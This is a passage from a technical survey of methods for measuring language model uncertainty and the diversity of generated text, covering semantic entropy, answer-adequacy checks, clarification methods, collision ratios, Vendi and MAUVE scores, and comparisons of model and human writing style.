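Later papers partly support the objection, because they disagree about what "aleatoric" covers. Tomov and colleagues exclude unclear questions because clarification can resolve them. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) counts unclear questions as aleatoric because improving the model would not make them clearer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) instead names three sources of uncertainty, each calling for a different action: gaps in knowledge, several valid answers and ambiguous prompts.

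### Semantic entropy

The best-known way to measure a model's uncertainty about an answer is *semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced. It ignores differences in wording and has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten.
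2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" pass this test as answers to "What is the capital of France?" A second language model checks the implication in both directions.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each group can replace them.

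In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.36 bits. Grouping the first two, since they mean the same thing, gives 0.47 bits, which better reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, mostly factual questions. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy averaged 0.691, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

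Semantic entropy can show that a model doesn't know the answer when a question has only one right answer. If no answer has a probability above 0.3, the right one doesn't either, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty is at least −log₂ 0.3, or 1.7 bits. Agreement among samples is a less reliable sign that the model does know, since it can repeat the same mistake. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the cases where all the samples had the same meaning were wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their semantic entropy method doesn't address consistent errors of this kind.

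### Ten dates and ten rivers

Suppose a weak model answers "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" ten times. It gives the correct year, 1869, three times, 1859 three times, 1871 twice, and 1856 and 1882 once each. The semantic entropy of these answers is 2.2 bits. The same model answers "Name a river" ten times with the Nile, Danube, Ganges, Amazon, Volga, Mekong, Rhine, Congo, Loire and Murray. Each answer forms its own group, so the semantic entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits.

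The river answers are all correct, but they have a higher uncertainty score than the conflicting dates. A system that refuses to answer when the score is above 2 bits would refuse both questions. Raising the threshold to 3 bits would make the system worse, since it would then guess the date and still refuse to name a river.

The grouping step can also separate compatible answers. In one case from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples gave a launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) explains that two compatible answers count as a disagreement when only one implies the other, as "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century" but not the other way round.

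### Tests with matched questions

*Why Don't You Know?* measures how badly several valid answers and ambiguous prompts mislead such methods. It builds on *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee's collection of questions with several correct answers. GPT-5 rewrote each question in three ways, and people checked and often edited the results. One version has a single right answer. Another asks for any one of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out something essential, for instance by replacing "the Jammu region" with "that region" in a question about an Indian language. The resulting dataset has 539 sets of three questions.

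One study tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1. It scored each measure by discarding the answers rated most uncertain and checking how much the accuracy of the rest improved. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than discarding at random. Averaged over the models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with a single answer and 0.429 on questions with several. The other 15 measures also scored lower on questions with several answers. For GPT-4.1, asking the model how confident it was worked best on single-answer questions, scoring 0.855, but this fell to 0.295 on questions with several answers.

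The same happened with newer models, on which the researchers could test only five measures. Counting the different meanings among GPT-5.6's samples scored 0.340 on single-answer questions and −0.029, slightly worse than chance, on questions with several valid answers. On two of the smaller models, however, several measures scored a little higher when there were several valid answers. The researchers suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, which would mean the measures fail most on models that have learned more.

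Ambiguous prompts caused the opposite error. The models usually picked one reading and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty looked low. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification on any of the 539 ambiguous questions, and the highest rate for any model was 3.5%. These rates probably understate the models' ability to ask for clarification, because the prompt told them to give only a short answer.

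Tomov and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with an estimate of each answer's true share, based on how often facts appear together in text. When questions had several valid answers, existing measures did little better than chance at finding where the models' probabilities were wrong. This standard is demanding, because a model that always answered "oxygen" to the fire triangle question would count as badly wrong, even though its answer would satisfy a user who wanted one component.

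### Checking each answer

A more direct approach is to judge the answers themselves. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, ask a judge, which may be a person or a language model, whether each sampled answer is adequate under some plausible reading of the prompt. Their measure, ProbAR, is the share that pass:

ProbAR = number of adequate answers / number of samples

With a reliable judge, the rivers score 10 out of 10 and the canal dates 3 out of 10. If the model had answered 1859 ten times, its semantic entropy would be 0, but so would its ProbAR, so ProbAR can also reveal a repeated mistake. Ilia and Aziz suggest using both measures together. When entropy is high, high adequacy means that the model can produce many good answers, while low adequacy suggests that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

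They drew ten samples per prompt from four sizes of OPT, a family of older models, and tested three tasks:

- questions about a passage, 123 of them ambiguous and 123 not
- 1,070 ambiguous general-knowledge questions
- predicting the next word of a text, where people also give many different answers

ProbAR predicted which answers were correct better than semantic entropy did in nearly all comparisons. The clearest exception was the 13-billion-parameter model on the general-knowledge questions. The OPT models' answers to those questions differed mostly in wording, which semantic entropy handles well. On 50 passage questions that the researchers labelled by hand, ProbAR with an automatic judge also beat semantic entropy with human grouping, so its advantage didn't come only from mistakes in the automatic grouping.

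The method depends heavily on its judge. For general-knowledge questions, the judge was a language model relying on its own knowledge, and Ilia and Aziz did not test its accuracy directly. If the judge also had 1859 as the year the canal opened, it would approve the wrong date. The answers were also short, such as a river's name. A yes-or-no verdict is less suited to longer answers, such as an essay with one false sentence.

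### Asking what the question means

Other methods try to find out why the answers differ. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* separates disagreement between readings of a question from uncertainty within each reading:

total entropy = entropy due to different readings + average entropy within a reading

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that suits this formula, the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to the two films, gives all its probability to Holloway for 1967, and splits it evenly between two actors for 2016. The total uncertainty is 1.5 bits. One bit comes from ambiguity about which film the user means, which the system should resolve by asking. The other 0.5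 bits come from uncertainty about the 2016 actor, which it should resolve by looking up the cast.

The formula doesn't help with the river example, because "Name a river" has only one reading. All 3.3 bits fall within that reading, so the method would count them as epistemic.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) varies the input, the model or the random sampling while holding the other two fixed, and measures semantic entropy each time. It treats disagreement between versions of the model as a gap in knowledge. But models can also disagree when all of them are right, for example if three models each always name a different part of the fire triangle. *CLAIM* (2026), which uses disagreement between several models to decide when to ask for clarification, seems open to the same problem.

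One way to check an explanation is to clarify the question and sample again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses this test: if uncertainty drops sharply after clarification, the question was probably ambiguous to that model. The phrase "to that model" matters, because a model that has never encountered the 2016 film can't see two answers. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish the ambiguity in the question from the part a given model can resolve. Their method, CircleClar, works in a loop:

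1. It asks the model several times for all plausible answers.
2. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer alone.
3. The model answers the clarified question several times, and the method keeps the original answer only if it comes back reliably.

If no answer remains, the system declines to respond. If one remains, it gives that answer, and if several do, it asks the user to clarify. Tang and colleagues found that this rule worked better overall than prompting the model to choose among the three actions. A 2026 method by Baan and three co-authors bases the choice on sampled answers, but in most settings it did little better than always taking the same action.

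Finding all the answers is still hard. CircleClar matched the reference answers best on average in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-5.5 on 1,000 ambiguous questions, it found exactly the right set of answers only 19.9% of the time, although mistakes in the reference answers probably lowered that figure. The loop can also keep a wrong answer if the model repeats it consistently.

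CircleClar's rule also fails on the rivers, for a different reason. Many rivers would remain after the loop, so the system would ask which one the user wants. Counting valid answers cannot show whether the user cares which one they get. A system could first identify the kind of request, as in the method of Jain and colleagues, though it will sometimes get that wrong.

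## Comparing a generator's variety with human variety

The spread of a generator's answers is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's answers to the same prompt differ. Ten different answers to "Name a river" are about what one would expect from ten people, but ten translations of "Good morning" with nothing in common would mean that something had gone wrong.

### Three sets of distances

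Giulianelli and colleagues compare the two prompt by prompt. They take one of their three distances, for words, grammar or meaning, and collect three sets of values for each prompt x:

- H(x), between pairs of human texts
- M(x), between pairs of the generator's texts
- C(x), between a text from the generator and a human text

The simplest comparison is the average of M(x) minus the average of H(x). The result is positive when the generator varies more than people do on that prompt and negative when it varies less.

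C(x) can show that a generator's answers differ from people's answers even when both sets are equally varied. Suppose people answer "How was your weekend?" with varied remarks about their weekends, and a generator answers with equally varied remarks about trains. M(x) and H(x) could be identical, but the distances in C(x) would be larger than those in H(x).

Averages can also hide differences. If half the human distances are 0.2 and half are 0.8, while the generator's are all 0.5, both averages are 0.5. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore also use the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average shift needed to turn one set of values into the other, which is 0.3 in this example.

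Texts from two groups of people never match perfectly, so a Wasserstein distance of 0 is an unrealistic target. To find a realistic one, the researchers split the human texts for each prompt into two groups and measure the distance between them, a comparison called the *human control group*.

### Too little variety in translation, too much in conversation

They applied the method to four tasks, using up to ten human texts (five for dialogue) and ten generated texts per prompt. The last three columns show the average difference between M(x) and H(x) when the generator samples from its unmodified probabilities.

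| Task | Prompts | Human texts per prompt | Generator | Words | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 500 | 10 | Opus-MT | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Simplifying a sentence | 2,000 | 10 | Flan-T5 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Writing a story | 759 | 5 to 92 | GPT-2 | 0.00 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Replying in a conversation | 1,028 | 5 | DialoGPT | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.06 |

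The generators varied less than people in translation and simplification and more than people in stories and dialogue. In stories, the excess was almost entirely in grammar. In one translation into German, ten people rendered "reacted cautiously" in six ways, while all ten generated versions used "vorsichtig reagiert". When a speaker in one conversation had to take a business call, people replied with short phrases such as "Sure! Go ahead." One of DialoGPT's replies was "You don't need a business call. You need a friend".

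The translation system looks much better when C(x), rather than M(x), is compared with H(x). For words, the Wasserstein distance between C(x) and H(x) was 0.07, against 0.04 for the human control group. The distance between M(x) and H(x) was 0.25. A likely reason is that a generator can repeat one typical translation and still be about as far from the human translations as they are from each other. C(x) alone can therefore fail to reveal a lack of variety, just as M(x) alone can fail to reveal answers on the wrong subject.

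Sampling methods such as top-k and top-p made little difference in most settings, and unmodified sampling matched human variety best on every task except dialogue. All four generators are small models from 2019 to 2022, and most had no training on human preferences, so newer assistants may not err in the same direction.

### The chance that two answers match

A more recent measure asks how often two answers coincide. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define the *collision probability* as the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

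C(p) = p₁² + p₂² + …

Suppose people choose among three answers with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their collision probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model that gives the same answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a collision probability of 0.815. The *collision ratio* R divides the model's value by the human one:

R = C(model) / C(people) = 0.815 / 0.38 ≈ 2.1

A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model varies more than people do. Dividing 1 by a collision probability gives the effective number of answers, which is how many equally likely answers would produce the same collision probability. This number is about 2.6 for the people and 1.2 for the model.

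Long texts almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues score their similarity from 0 to 1 and average the scores. If similarity is defined as 1 minus a distance, the result is 1 minus the average of M(x) or H(x). The collision ratio then uses the same averages as Giulianelli and colleagues' simplest comparison.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model can't get the variety badly wrong if it gets the probabilities nearly right. They measure the error in the probabilities with the *KL divergence*, KL(p‖q), which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty from the previous section but with natural logarithms. With p for the human shares and q for the model's, the theorem is

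|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

In the example, the gap is 0.435 and the KL divergence is about 0.52, whose square root is 0.72. The proof uses the fact that the collision probability is an average, over pairs of answers, of a number between 0 and 1. Such an average can't differ between two distributions of pairs by more than their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pairs. Since a pair of independent answers has twice the KL divergence of one answer, this limit equals the square root of the KL divergence for one answer.

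The theorem works in only one direction, so an R of 1 does not show that the model's shares match the human ones. If a model gave the three answers shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the reverse of the human order, R would be exactly 1. The bound also becomes useless for long texts, because the KL divergence adds up over the tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 500-token answer has a divergence of 5, so the bound allows a gap of 2.2, although no gap can be larger than 1.

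### What more training data does to the ratio

*Mode collapse* often sounds like a built-in defect of language models. Skobelev and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning, at least, has no built-in direction. If b is the difference between a model's average probabilities over many training runs and the true ones, the expected collision probability is

true collision probability + variance between runs + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b

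The variance and the squared errors can only make the model more repetitive. Suppose the true shares are 0.5 and 0.5, and training on small samples gives 0.9 and 0.1 in half the runs and the reverse in the other half. The average is right, but every model has a collision probability of 0.82, when the true value is 0.5. The last term can be negative. For example, a model that gives two answers equal probability when the true shares are 0.9 and 0.1 underestimates the common answer and so varies too much.

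To check this, the researchers trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. The output of models that started from random settings varied too much with the smallest training dataset and too little with most of the larger ones.

They then fine-tuned four models on answers to three opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. For each question, they sorted respondents into demographic groups and compared each model's answers with those of every group that had at least 60 respondents. Each cell shows the median collision ratio before and after fine-tuning on all the available data.

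| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 |

Training on about 3,000 examples was enough to bring every median ratio within 10% of 1, but training on fewer sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. On the General Social Survey, the ratio for Qwen3.5 2B rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before falling again. The human figures in the table include people whose answers were used in training, but for people held out of training, the final medians were still between 1.01 and 1.05.

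The smaller Qwen model also shows that a ratio near 1 doesn't mean a model gives each answer as often as people do. Before fine-tuning, its variety was about right on all three surveys. But for every model and survey, the median total variation distance between the model's shares and the human ones was at least 0.318, so typically at least about a third of the model's probability would have to move to other answers to match the human shares. Fine-tuning on all the data reduced that distance to between 0.06 and 0.11, which is better evidence that the models had learned the human shares than the ratios are.

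For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of Python programs. They converted each program into a tree, ignoring names and layout, and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Two accepted solutions to one simple problem differed by 2 changes across 68 nodes, a similarity of 0.97. The table shows the median ratios for problems that could be scored both before and after fine-tuning, and the share of sampled programs that Python could parse.

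| Model | Collision ratio | Readable programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 → 0.97 | 95% → 91% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 → 0.97 | 99% → 92% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 → 0.92 | 43% → 67% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 → 1.00 | 14% → 90% |

Qwen3.5 4B had too little variety on the surveys and too much on the programs, so a model's variety has to be judged separately for each task. The coding figures are weaker evidence than the survey figures because the comparison leaves out unreadable programs, which were most of what Qwen3.5 4B wrote before fine-tuning, and because the default settings differed between models. All four models also have at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants.

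### What the Vendi score and MAUVE miss

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took from ecology, is another effective number. Its calculation starts with a table K of the similarities between all n texts, where each text has a similarity of 1 with itself. The eigenvalues of K/n, written λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1, so one can treat them like probabilities and compute their entropy:

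Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if they have nothing in common. For two texts with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.4.

The Vendi score can detect differences in variety that average pairwise similarity misses. Suppose two essays have a similarity of 1 if they share both viewpoint and tone, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. One collection has two blunt essays for gun ownership and two measured essays against it. Another has one essay for each combination of tone and viewpoint, so tone doesn't depend on viewpoint. The average similarity between two different essays is one third in both collections, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and about 2.8 for the second.

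Average similarity also becomes insensitive when there are many kinds of answer. Going from 10 equally common, completely different kinds to 20 lowers the chance of a match only from 0.10 to 0.05, while the Vendi score doubles. The collision ratio avoids this problem because it divides one chance by the other. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of related measures. If similarity is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, one of these measures equals 1 divided by the collision probability in the sample.

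The Vendi score is calculated without human texts, so judging whether a generator's score is high or low requires the score of an equal number of human texts. Random strings of words would score very high. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

MAUVE, a measure from Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, does include human texts, but usually from many prompts at once. It has four steps:

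1. Turn thousands of human and generated texts into embeddings.
2. Sort all of them into clusters, and record what share of the human texts and of the generated texts falls into each cluster.
3. Compare each set of shares with mixtures of the two, using the KL divergence. The mixtures are necessary because the divergence becomes infinite when a cluster contains texts from only one source.
4. Plot the results for all the mixtures as a curve and measure the area under it. The area is 1 if the two sets of shares are identical and smaller if they differ.

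The curve covers two kinds of error: text that people would hardly ever write, and human text that the generator never produces. The researchers tested 5,000 generated texts per task from GPT-2 and another model of that time, and the scores correlated with human judgements.

Pooling stories from different prompts can hide a lack of variety within each prompt. Suppose that for each of two prompts, half the people write a sad story and half write a funny one. A generator that always writes a sad story for one prompt and a funny one for the other has no variety in mood on either. But if the clusters group stories by mood rather than by prompt, the generator gets a perfect score of 1. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the related point that measures of this type don't explicitly measure diversity, although diversity affects them.

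### Whether the measures match human judgement

All these measures depend on how two texts are compared. How similar two answers must be to count as alike is disputed, but there is some evidence about which comparisons people would agree with. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked paid workers to write five responses to the same prompt, making the content of the responses as different as possible. The workers then chose one of their responses and rephrased it five times. A good measure of variety in content should score the first set higher than the second.

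If someone asks "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", "Nothing, really" and "You won't believe what happened!" are different answers, while "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" are nearly the same answer in different words.

Tevet and Berant collected 200 sets for each of three tasks and calculated how well each measure's score correlated with the type of set.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completing three words |
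|---|---|---|---|
| Share of word sequences that are unique | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Distance between sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Ratings by other people | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings did much better than counting word sequences, but people did better still. The embedding model dates from 2019, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

The result was different when the researchers varied a model's temperature instead. The share of unique word sequences then tracked the temperature more closely than human ratings did, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 against 0.69 to 0.81. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes a text's form, not its content. A developer who raises the temperature and measures variety by counting unique word sequences could therefore report a large gain that readers would hardly notice.

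Human ratings have problems too. Raters gave low diversity scores to varied sets of bad texts, so the researchers had to tell them to ignore quality. Raters also found it hard to judge more than ten responses at once. Averaged ratings of pairs of replies tracked temperature less well than ratings of whole sets did (0.74 against 0.81), which is a minor reason for caution about methods that compare texts only in pairs.

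### Predicting the next word

Comparing single words avoids having to decide how similar two texts are. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used a collection in which about 40 people had guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 English passages. They measured the total variation distance between the human and model shares at each point. This distance is 0.4 for the shares in the earlier three-answer example and 0.3 for the model with the reversed shares. That model had a perfect collision ratio, so the distance reveals an error that the ratio misses.

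Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42 on average. The distance from people was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for the much larger BLOOM and 0.76 for the ChatGPT of the time. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for a list of 40 words instead of asking 40 separate times, its distance rose to 0.82. GPT-2 did worst where people's guesses varied most.

Training can reduce these distances. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant on all the words that people had guessed for part of the same collection. On the remaining passages, the model's distance from people fell from 0.81 to 0.50, close to the 0.44 between two human groups. Training on only the word in the original passage hardly helped. Training on only the most common guess reduced the distance to 0.56, so the less common guesses contained useful information. However, the fine-tuned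 model got worse at questions with one correct answer, so variety learned on one kind of task can evidently spread to tasks where it does harm.

### Newer tests with stories and single words

*Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compares people and language models on a task in which they give the first word that comes to mind after a cue. For each of 490 cues, the study used answers from 100 people and 100 samples from each of three models. People gave 38.4 different answers per cue on average. At a temperature of 1, Mistral 7B gave 14.5, Llama 3.1 8B gave 6.8 and Qwen 2.5 32B gave 1.4. After "beach", 47% of people said "sand", while Qwen did so in all 100 samples. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that Qwen resembles one typical person more than a group of people.

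Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, tested four models on 500 story prompts, each with ten human stories. They generated 100,000 stories using five sampling settings. For each prompt, they calculated the average distance between stories in meaning, words and grammar, and plotted the three averages as one point. They then compared the outline of the 500 human points with the outline of each model's points. The best overlap was 0.434 out of 1, from the small base model Gemma 2B at a temperature of 0.7. Instruction-tuned models had larger outlines than people, but these overlapped the human outline no better than those of base models.

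In that study, a large outline means that the amount of variety changes a lot from prompt to prompt, so a model could have one even if its stories were mostly alike. The overlap also doesn't match up the prompts, so a model could score well even if it varied most on the prompts where people vary least. The earlier work of Giulianelli and colleagues found that GPT-2's stories had too much variety in grammar and about the right amount in words and meaning, though Garces Arias and colleagues describe those stories as less varied than human ones.

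The models in both studies are fairly small and date from 2024 or earlier. The studies' results differ enough to suggest that we shouldn't infer a current assistant's variety from an older model's, or its variety in stories from its variety in single words.

### The right amount of variety in bad answers

A generator can match human variety with answers that no person would accept. Giulianelli and colleagues found that DialoGPT's replies in a conversation with a marriage proposal varied about as much as human replies, but one of them was "It's not a question of the strength or weakness of the plot." In the coding experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, the human programs were all accepted solutions, but the generated programs only had to be syntactically valid Python. A ratio of 1 in that experiment therefore doesn't show that the generated programs solved the problem.

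Raising the temperature can produce this kind of match. In the word-association test, raising it from 1 to 2 increased Mistral's number of different answers per cue from 14.5 to 33.8, close to the human 38.4. But its answers became much less typical of what people say. Their typicality score fell from 1.50 to 0.63, compared with an average of 1.67 for human answers. Measuring only the number of different answers would miss this decline and make the change look like a big improvement.

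So a comparison of variety needs a separate check of the answers, such as the share that a careful judge finds adequate.

### How many human answers are enough

A generator can easily produce a thousand answers to a prompt, but human answers are scarce. If one writer in ten would give a certain answer, the chance that nobody in a sample gives it is 59% with five writers, 35% with ten, and 1.5% with 40. A generator that gives such an answer may therefore seem to vary too much only because too few people were asked.

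Five texts form ten pairs, but splitting them to create a control group leaves one group with only two texts, which form a single pair. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore have no human control for dialogue, the task on which their generator's excess variety was clearest. The collision ratio can also be undefined. If ten answers are equally common, five people will all give different ones about 30% of the time, which makes the estimated human collision probability 0.

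When the average distance between texts is averaged over many prompts, random errors tend to cancel out, so five replies per conversation can support a conclusion about a thousand conversations, even if they are too few to judge any one of them. But the Wasserstein and total variation distances are never negative, so random differences push them upwards and don't cancel. Part of the 0.42 distance between the two halves of the next-word group probably comes from having only about 20 people in each half. This effect is smaller in the comparisons with models, which used about 40 people and at least 40 samples, so the models were probably further from human variety than the published gap suggests.

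## Whether the range of writing styles is preserved

A generator could answer the question about guns at home with four different opinions, all written in the same measured voice. The answers would cover the viewpoints, but none would sound like the parent who worries about the kids every day.

A generator's style can have a *shifted average* compared with human style, for example if it uses more nouns than people do on average. It can also have a *reduced range*, meaning that its texts differ from one another less than people's texts do. Either can occur without the other, but many studies measure a shifted average and draw conclusions about a reduced range.

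### Measuring style apart from content

One approach is to count features whose frequency depends little on the topic. The linguist Douglas Biber compiled a widely used list of these, including hedges such as "almost", passive verbs with no named agent, and *nominalisations* (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"). Genre still affects the counts, since a diary will contain more first-person pronouns than a contract.

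Researchers also count favourite words and phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found "one of the most" 2,787 times in its larger collection of model texts and 870 times in the human one. These counts are comparable only if the collections are about the same size.

A third approach is to train a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to predict who wrote a text. High accuracy means that the sources differ consistently, but not that one is less varied. If a model used the word "tapestry" in every text and people never did, a classifier could tell them apart perfectly even if the model's prose was otherwise as varied as human prose. Some embeddings aim to capture style by placing texts by the same author close together.

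### From texts to a comparison of spread

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compares human and model prose on 66 of Biber's features. The first four steps below come from that study's design, and the fifth is needed to compare ranges.

1. Take two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each human text.
2. Give the model the first passage and ask for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction.
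3. Count each feature in the model's continuation and in the writer's own second passage, and convert the counts to rates per 1,000 words.
4. Compare the average rates.
5. Compare how much the rates vary between writers with how much they vary between the model's continuations.

The table shows invented rates of nominalisation for four writers and two models.

| Source of the second passage | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 | Writer 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
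|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writers themselves | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 25 | 12.9 |
| Model A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 12.9 |
| Model B | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 2.6 |

Model A has a shifted average but keeps the full human range, while model B has the right average but has lost most of the range. A study that stopped at step 4 would detect only model A's problem.

Some of the spread is due to chance. A rate of 10 per 1,000 words means only five nominalisations in a 500-word passage, and random variation in such a small count typically moves the rate by 4 or 5. Two passages by the same writer will therefore differ too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) allows for this by dividing the average difference between model and human passages by the standard error of the differences between consecutive human passages. To measure chance variation in a model,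 one can generate several continuations of the same opening. If model B's continuations of writer 1 alone ranged from 22 to 28, its small differences between writers would probably be due to chance rather than adaptation to each writer.

### A different average style

Reinhart and colleagues started with 12,000 texts, from academic papers to television scripts, and kept the 8,290 for which all six models gave usable continuations. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalisations 2.1 times as often. Both effects were large (1.38 and 1.23 standard deviations). GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts.

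A classifier that used only the 66 features picked the right source out of seven 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It mistook 4.2% of model texts for human ones. Most of the time when it was wrong, it confused two sizes of the same model, so a larger model did not write much more like a person. The base versions of Llama 3 used the features at rates closer to those of human writers than the versions trained to follow instructions did.

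Reinhart and colleagues conclude that models struggle to match human stylistic variation, but their main numbers are evidence of a shift in average style, which can happen without any loss of variation. If a model doubled every writer's rate of nominalisation, for example, the spread between writers would also double. The word counts come closer to supporting the conclusion. "Tapestry" is unremarkable in a novel, but a model that also uses such words in news and academic prose blurs differences between genres that human writers maintain.

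Writing or editing with a language model also shifts the average style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models contained 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56%, while people who revised essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Fewer pronouns make an essay less personal, but these averages don't measure whether the essays became more alike.

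### Evidence of a reduced range

*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) compared the grammar of 12 *New York Times* writers with that of several models. The writers differed more from each other than from a model, and the models hardly differed from each other. The paper calls model text "averaged", but the combined text of many people would also tend to be closer to each writer than the writers are to each other. The result therefore doesn't establish how much one model's texts differ from each other.

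Comparing whole distributions is more informative. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, models imitated speakers on the BBC programme *Question Time*. The most common number of connecting words such as "because" and "therefore" was the same for models and people, but only the people included a long tail of speakers who used many more. The models' range was therefore narrower even though the typical value was the same, but the effect was small (0.24). The imitations also almost never used "I think". That effect was much larger (0.87), but it is mainly a shift in the average. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* found a narrower range of sentence lengths in six older models, which kept more of their sentences between 10 and 30 tokens than journalists did.

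Measures of vocabulary can give the opposite result. In one group of texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, models scored 191 on a measure of lexical diversity and people scored 97. But the measure covers only the variety of words within each text, so a model could score highly while using the same wide vocabulary in every text.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test, comparing the variance of a writing-complexity score before and after language models rewrote a set of texts. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro each rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, once to rephrase them and once to correct their syntax and grammar. In 11 of the 12 resulting comparisons, the variance fell by between a sixth and a half. It rose by 23% in the other, Llama's corrections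 of the abstracts. The rise and one of the falls were not statistically significant. Variance exaggerates the change a reader might notice, because halving it reduces the standard deviation by only 29%.

They also tracked about 780,000 published stories, local news articles and abstracts over several years. The variance in all three collections declined after ChatGPT's release. However, it had already been declining in abstracts, and the estimated amount of AI text did not significantly predict the change in news. These trends are consistent with the results of the rewriting experiment, but changes in who was writing could also have contributed.

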